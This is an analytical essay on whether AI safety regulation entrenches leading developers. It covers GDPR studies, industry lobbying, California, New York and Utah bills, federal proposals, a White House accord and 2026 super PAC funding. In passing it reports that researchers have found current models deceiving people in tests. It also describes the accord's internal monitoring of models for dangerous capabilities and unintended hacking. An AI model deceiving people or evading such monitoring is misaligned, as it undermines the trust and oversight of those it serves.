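The largest effects were on new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the apps left the store around the time GDPR enforcement began. Their exit affected few users, since together they had only about 3.3% of the market.

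The fall in new apps mattered more. Entry dropped by 47.2%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. Developers are evidently bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a cost that keeps about half of new apps off the market also prevents many successful ones. The economists estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of their surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay. Their model assumes that the missing apps would have been as good, on average, as those that launched, and it leaves out any privacy benefit that users did not notice.

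The study's main weakness is that it has no proper control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but the averages for developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and her colleagues think the law affected developers everywhere, but something else could have caused the disappearances.

Several findings support the claim that the new privacy rules drove apps out and deterred new ones. Exits jumped in the quarter when enforcement began, and apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter. Fewer new apps also entered Apple's App Store, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely cause. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements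 and costs.

Investors also became more cautious after enforcement of the GDPR began. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, the association that published their work, reports that monthly EU deals fell 26.1% relative to US deals, and 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. The fall was largest in the first six months and partly continued over the next six, when the data end. Their earlier paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), estimated a 17.6% fall in weekly deals, using only four months of data after enforcement began.

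A comparison with the United States can exaggerate Europe's loss. If the law moves ten deals from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses ten deals but the gap between Europe and the United States grows by twenty. But the economists found much the same effect when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so deals moving to America are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that rely heavily on data with those that do not. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or invest alone, so young European companies may have lost experienced backers as well as money.

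### What users got, and what carries over to AI

Users did gain some privacy. The share of new apps that requested at least one sensitive permission fell from roughly 50% before the GDPR to close to 44% afterwards. Part of this drop continued an older trend, and when Janßen and her colleagues allowed for that, the estimated effect shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3.

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review by one of the economists behind the vendor study, concludes that the literature has largely, though not universally, found harm to firms, along with some measurable improvements in privacy. He warns that companies complied unevenly, that regulators enforced unevenly, and that the law changed what researchers can observe. (A visitor who refuses tracking may vanish from a data set without ever leaving the website.)

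The app study is strong evidence against putting the same duties on everyone. It is much less informative about a law that covers only companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. Many of the hundreds of thousands of small sellers in the app market would give up over a cost of a few thousand euros, but no company would abandon plans for a frontier model over that amount.

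The investment studies are more relevant because deals in consumer-facing ventures fell as investors reacted to a law that was not yet being enforced. Investors might likewise avoid a start-up that hopes to become a frontier developer, even while it is small enough to be exempt. That would hurt a few ambitious companies. The far larger number that build products on other companies' models would have little to fear, unless the law also put duties on them.

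The EU's AI Act is closer to the subject than the GDPR, but estimates of its total cost are forecasts that depend heavily on how many AI systems the law is assumed to treat as high-risk and how much of the required work companies are assumed to do anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies run 10,000 systems and full compliance costs €100,000 for each high-risk one. If 5% of the systems are high-risk and companies would have done half the work anyway, the law costs €25 million. If 20% are high-risk and companies would have done none of it, the law costs €200 million. The entrenchment argument depends on whether the burden falls on Google or on its smallest competitor, which neither total would show.

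### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei of RAND and Harvard Law School held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. His co-authors then coded the transcripts.

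| Channel | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, panels and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university laboratories that also need the company's computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of how a model was trained | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' regard for famous engineers and executives | 7 |
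| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

Only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel. One expert mentioned deliberate delay, and one mentioned burying officials in information.

These numbers show how many experts thought of a channel but don't measure how well it works. The sample is small, and Wei chose it partly for convenience. But anonymous interviews are a sensible way to learn about private dinners, which leave few records.

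Agenda-setting is the finding that applies most directly to rules for a few large developers. One expert complained that companies "essentially" set the agenda for regulation when they announce their own standards, such as Anthropic's policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards. This can happen without bribery. If only a few companies have ever tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, officials who want to require such tests will probably start from the ones those companies already use. A law that binds fewer companies may also leave officials with fewer people to consult.

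Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the extent of its influence. Wei and his co-authors count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest, which is hard to judge. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly all the interviews.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

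Before a federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them. One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies win at this stage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match or check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested part of that theory on comments about AI.

The researchers began with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates and some attachments, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against more than 100 comments they had marked by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six groups.

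For a comment of typical length, the study's statistical model predicts about four citations from a business, seven from a trade association, and nine or ten from a civil society group or university. Individuals cited the least. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, including civil society groups, universities, companies and trade associations, made more than half of all self-citations.

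This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations, but weak evidence about how much power companies have. A developer describing its own unreleased model may have nothing to cite and yet know more than any other commenter. The business group also includes companies of every kind, so the averages may not describe OpenAI or Google. Tran and her colleagues acknowledge that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and that they could not measure whether any comment changed a rule.

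The researchers go too far when they call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of sources. In the typology they borrow, an honest broker widens the range of policies an official can consider. A group can cite many kinds of sources and still argue for only one policy, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported.

Earlier research is mixed on whether public comments matter. Some studies find that agencies respond disproportionately to businesses. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that when an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend themselves in court.

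### What companies have asked for

The experts Wei interviewed, who mostly feared weak rules, described industry efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. One congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and his co-authors add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. These accounts do not fit the view that safety rules are mainly a device to shut out competitors, since one would then expect the leading companies to lobby for strict rules.

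The challengers also lobbied. Two of the experts independently cited Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. According to Ball, large technology companies have often used existing regulations to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers.

Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said the idea of a regulatory barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps nearly everyone out. The other thought AI developers had no use for a barrier against competitors because they had not yet commercialised their products. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it is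 a poor description of Anthropic just before its share sale, and the interviews cannot show what the company wants now.

A former congressional staffer gave Wei the most plausible account of how safety rules could entrench the leading AI companies. A large company may ask the government to turn its existing practices into law, so that its competitors have to match them. That might explain support for disclosure rules, but not Amodei's call for a slower pace, because Anthropic was not already moving slowly.

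## How parties and companies lined up on AI bills

From 2024 to 2026, the largest AI developers mostly fought the stricter safety bills or kept their distance, even when the bills exempted nearly all their smaller rivals. If safety rules protected these developers from competition, we would expect them to lobby for the rules. Both parties were divided. Prominent Democrats opposed California's SB 1047, and a Republican White House helped to stop a Republican's AI safety bill in Utah.

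### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, so a start-up with $90 million to spend on training a new model was exempt, whatever the model could do. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, became a "developer" under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would only rise with inflation.

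Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

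The bill would also have advanced part of the access agenda by setting up the consortium to plan CalCompute, the public cloud that SB 53 revived a year later. One of the bill's sponsoring organisations, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic issues. Its press release *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) promoted the safety rules and the public cloud together.

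Many opponents nevertheless argued that the bill would hurt competition. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Khanna, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Khanna thought it would punish small businesses and individual entrepreneurs. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that it would hurt university researchers and open-source developers.

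This criticism fits the early drafts better than the final bill. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed covered any model above 10²⁶ operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. If Ball is right that the cost of a given capability falls tenfold in about a year, that definition would soon have applied to small companies. Wiener later added the $100 million test, which removed most of this problem.

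The final bill could still hurt small companies indirectly. A developer's duty of care extended to copies of its model that other people had altered, including by removing the safeguards, and its protocol had to explain how it tested for such alterations. Meta cannot control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. The bill did not outlaw open weights, because the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting one of Meta's models had no duties under the bill, but it would have had no new Meta model to build on if Meta had decided that releasing the next one was too risky. That worry about open models is reasonable, although it depends on a guess about how Meta would have reacted.

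Meta and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules instead. Anthropic objected to the early version. After Wiener accepted several of its amendments, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not endorse it. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, said California should probably pass the bill. The entrenchment theory predicts that OpenAI and Meta would have supported it, since both could easily have paid for an auditor and a start-up below the threshold did not need one.

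The California Assembly passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry of the same name. The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the 48. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly.

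Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

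Khanna opposed the bill because it would hurt small companies, and Newsom vetoed it partly because it left them out, so no threshold could have satisfied both men. Newsom did not argue that the bill would entrench anyone, and he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He opened his veto message by boasting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests another reason for caution. The state's Chamber of Commerce was more direct, thanking him and saying the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk.

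Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He used the language of left-wing critics of Big Tech to defend a bill that many in Silicon Valley considered the work of doomers.

### Washington's attempts to stop the states

In 2025 the argument moved to whether states should be allowed to make AI laws. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

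The vote count exaggerates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, fell apart. Blackburn was worried about children's safety online and about AI copying musicians' voices. The vote is good evidence that Republicans would not give technology companies ten years without state rules, but weak evidence of what they thought about the risk of human extinction from AI.

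The developers were divided. OpenAI had asked the White House that spring to shield companies from state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast. Sacks later alleged that Anthropic wanted state laws in order to burden its rivals. Amodei's opposition is consistent with that allegation, but also with Anthropic believing its own warnings and expecting no federal law.

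Republicans tried again in September 2025, when Michael Baumgartner, a congressman from Washington state, proposed a temporary moratorium. Democratic leaders were slow to resist. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported that in December, Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, avoided taking a position because the matter had not yet reached "the leadership level".

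Trump acted without Congress on December 11, 2025. In Executive Order 14365, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, called the order "an industry giveaway disguised as a competitiveness strategy" in an op-ed for Common Dreams.

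An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has argued since the order came out, but it can put pressure on a state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and that in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires notice. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

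The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has made the industry's case for a single national standard. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so nearly the whole estimate depends on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

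Matt Schruers, head of CCIA, also argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Schruers's example of online safety laws that require a service to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information it may collect to do so. He is right that a small service would struggle with fifty versions of such a law, because each version adds a fixed cost. The argument is much weaker for laws on frontier models, because companies too small to be covered have no obligations under them in any state.

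### State laws with a $500 million line

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose their practices. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

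Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of the state's own rules. Anthropic gave up little by supporting the bill, which mostly required what the company was already doing. This fits the former congressional staffer's account of companies turning their existing practices into law. The charge of shutting out start-ups is harder to support, because a company with $20 million in revenue is exempt from duties that its larger competitors must meet.

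New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December, days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it to closely match SB 53, including the $500 million threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the result. In both California and New York, a Democratic governor turned a ban on unsafe releases into a disclosure law, and the big companies preferred the disclosure laws.

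In 2025 the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813. Like Ball's proposal, it offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-licensed private body certified them. Certification was voluntary, so the law would not bar any company from the market, but a start-up that could not afford it would face legal risks that its larger rivals were partly shielded from.

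In Utah, the conflict was among Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, wrote HB 286 with the same two thresholds as SB 53. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, publish child protection plans for popular chatbots, and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

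Vance had promised a level playing field for "little tech", but his administration fought a bill that reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. The administration might reply that fifty such laws would slow the whole industry in its competition with China, but preventing that slowdown would not particularly protect small American companies. Fiefia later unseated a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

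### The federal bill for frontier developers

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined federal safety duties with a three-year preemption of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The 269-page draft required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the preemption.

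Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. This would be a good deal for frontier developers, because those three areas are the core of SB 53 and Utah's bill.

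On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a plan to turn that clause into "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. For example, if Congress required developers to report an incident within 72 hours, the federal rule would override a state's ten-day deadline but not a 24-hour one. In practice, a national company would follow the strictest state, so a floor would give the industry uniformity only if Congress matched that state. Butler wants Congress to match it, while Schruers wants one standard that works in all fifty states.

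Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Trahan might go ahead without him, and that her new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" most wanted governments to be able to slow down this activity.

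### Two bills from Sanders

Sanders introduced his data-centre moratorium on March 25, 2026, without a Senate co-sponsor, and Ocasio-Cortez backed it in the House. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. It would bar companies from building such sites or upgrading existing ones.

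The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains and protect them from displacement. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, receive subsidies or harm the environment, and they would need unionised labour and the local community's consent. Most of these conditions belong to the access agenda, so the moratorium is partly a bargaining tool, because technology companies that have blocked such laws for years would need Congress to pass them to end the halt.

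The bill's findings attack billionaires as people to restrain, but also treat their warnings about AI as expert evidence. They quote Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Larry Ellison and Mark Zuckerberg or describe their plans, and give each man's net worth ($826.6 billion in Musk's case). They also cite Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction and the 2023 pause letter.

The moratorium could entrench some of these billionaires. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would keep the data centres they already own, and nobody else could build one. Start-ups would have to rent from them while demand rose and supply stayed fixed. The bill does not exempt public computing or universities, so CalCompute could not offer an alternative. The moratorium would also hurt the big companies, because they plan to expand, but of all the measures here it comes closest to what critics of slowdowns fear.

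The bill would also ban exports of AI data-centre chips to any country without comparable laws. Nearly every country currently lacks them, so the ban would hurt Nvidia badly.

In September Sanders went further. With Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and names Yassamin Ansari among the original sponsors in the House. The bill would do three main things:

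- Ban superintelligence permanently. The sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- Pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has written safety rules. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system in the meantime, or deploy one they had not yet released.
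- Require federal approval afterwards. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get permission again before releasing it.

People who recklessly broke some of these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to operate. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The definitions are very broad for a law with such penalties. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban extends to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. Researchers have found current models deceiving people in tests, so read literally, the ban might cover products now on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs.

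The computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act and close to outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. The new department's secretary would adjust it every year. According to The Standard, the test is based only on computing power, so it would also cover developers with little money or revenue. During the pause, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models, while companies behind them could not catch up. The approval system that followed would be the kind of rule that burdens newcomers most.

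The record does not show eager support for the bill from the big developers. The people from AI companies who endorsed it were individual employees. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Casar said that some in the technology industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

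Brendan Steinhauser, a safety advocate who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In a statement the same day, Khanna asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Two moderates, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, proposed a much milder Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

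Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* noted that the superintelligence bill was still in committee in November. That bill, the moratorium and the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could still veto them.

### The White House accord

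Six days after Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Trump announced a voluntary alternative. Six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Google's Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang. Bezos and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

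Each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee it all. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

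On October 4, Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a December 3 meeting with the task force, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

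The accord fits the theory of regulatory capture better than most of the bills do. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for the industry, and the document allows for those standards to become law later. A start-up may one day have to meet rules that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves. Vance had compared the companies' campaign for regulation to a Trojan horse only weeks before his own administration gave them this role. But the accord does not yet apply to smaller companies, and it does not slow any company down.

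### Who backed what

| Measure | Whom it binds | Supporters | Opponents or critics | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Wiener, Economic Security California Action, Musk; Anthropic, mildly | OpenAI, Meta, CalChamber, Khanna, Pelosi | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | States | House Republicans, Cruz | Amodei, Blackburn | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
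| SB 53, California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Wiener, Anthropic | OpenAI wanted other regimes to count instead | Law since 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | States with "onerous" AI laws | Trump | EPIC, Alliance for Secure AI | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Close to SB 53 after changes | Hochul; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Technology trade groups | Signed; takes effect in 2027 |
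| HB 286, Utah | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Fiefia | White House | Died in the state Senate |
| Data-centre moratorium | Anyone building or upgrading an AI data centre | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Khanna | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, and states | Obernolte, Trahan | EPIC and CCIA want different forms of preemption | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers above 10²⁵ operations | Sanders, Casar, Ansari, some AI company employees | Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse it | In committee |
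| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Trump and the six companies | No enforcement to oppose | First deadlines on December 31 |

The entrenchment argument depends on finding a rule that burdens small developers and that the leading companies support, but the table contains none. The companies' positions follow the strictness of the rules more closely than the effect on rivals. OpenAI's choices are consistent with a simple dislike of binding rules: it opposed SB 1047, wanted substitutes for SB 53, welcomed a softened RAISE Act and signed an unenforceable accord.

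Anthropic fits this pattern less well. It came to view SB 1047 favorably, endorsed SB 53 early and opposed the moratorium on state laws, although a friendlier stance would have pleased the White House. If these positions were a strategy, as Sacks would say, they were an odd one, because the bills would apply to Anthropic too, and in 2024 it had much less revenue than Google or Meta to cover the cost of compliance.

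Public positions can mislead, as Wei and his co-authors warned, because a company can shape a bill before it is published. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 and the resemblance between SB 53 and the industry's own safety policies are both signs of influence. That influence made the bills less strict for everyone they covered, which works against people who want a slowdown but does not hurt start-ups.

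Sanders's two bills were the most likely to entrench the leading AI companies, even though he is the senator least likely to favour them. Neither bill included a revenue exemption, perhaps because many exceptions would weaken a moratorium. An antimonopolist who wanted to support him could ask for an exemption for public and university computing, and for AI Now's fair-access rules to apply to cloud companies during the halt.

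## Campaign money, advocacy funding and the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections, and each had grounds to accuse the other of serving a rich elite. Leading the Future got nearly all its disclosed money from three households. Public First got most of its money from a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, and the nonprofit's largest known donor is Anthropic.

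### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million in promised funding, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light federal rules that would override state laws. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to help allies and punish opponents in both parties. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm called Think Big and a Republican arm called American Mission.

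The network announced much larger sums than it reported to the government. It claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but NOTUS found only $50.3 million in the main committee's filing. It later claimed $140 million, but Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $80.8 million in disclosed contributions by November 22, 2026. Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not disclose its donors.

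Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's main committee disclosed raising through March 31, 2026. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

The spending totals in these records include transfers between affiliated committees. Of the $24.4 million that the main committee had spent by the end of March, $20 million went to its own two arms. It moved another $20 million to them in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding up the committees' totals therefore counts that money twice. A better measure is independent expenditures, the money a committee spends directly on supporting or opposing a candidate. Leading the Future's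 network reported $37.3 million of these in 50 federal races.

Even that figure is incomplete. NDTV Profit's syndicated report *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put the network's total at $54 million or more. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules.

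Meta built its own committees. The Reform Compass, in *Paying for Power*, a newsletter article, says it put more than $65 million into four of them. But an unofficial tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, found in June 2026 that they had spent only $1.9 million. The two largest, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant. (Dormant money can still have some effect, because a state legislator may not want to be the first person it is used against.)

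### Public First and Anthropic

The Public First network began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it and push for stricter AI rules. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

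In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later attributed half of the $80 million to the company. The nonprofit does not publish a list of donors, and the February gift is public because Anthropic chose to announce it.

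Anthropic stipulated that its donation to Public First Action could not be used on elections. A CNBC article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the first $20 million was for educating the public about AI policy. But if Public First Action already planned to spend $20 million on education, the donation freed the same amount for campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

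The network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.7 million by September 30, and Transformer traces $15.4 million of that to Public First Action, a nonprofit. A voter who looked up the funding behind one of the PAC's advertisements would mostly find that nonprofit's name.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or claimed | $140 million in commitments | $80 million raised by its nonprofit | More than $65 million |
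| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $37.3 million (November 22) | $23.3 million (October 22) | Much of the $1.9 million spent by June went to state races |
| Total spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | No comparable figure |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic | Meta |
| Undisclosed | Donors to Build American AI | Most donors to Public First Action | Little about the source, since Meta pays |

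Leading the Future spent more than Public First according to federal filings, even allowing for the filings' different dates, but Public First spent more if its own total is right. Andreessen's complaint about "dark money" applies to much of Public First's funding, but the network he funds also has a secretive nonprofit.

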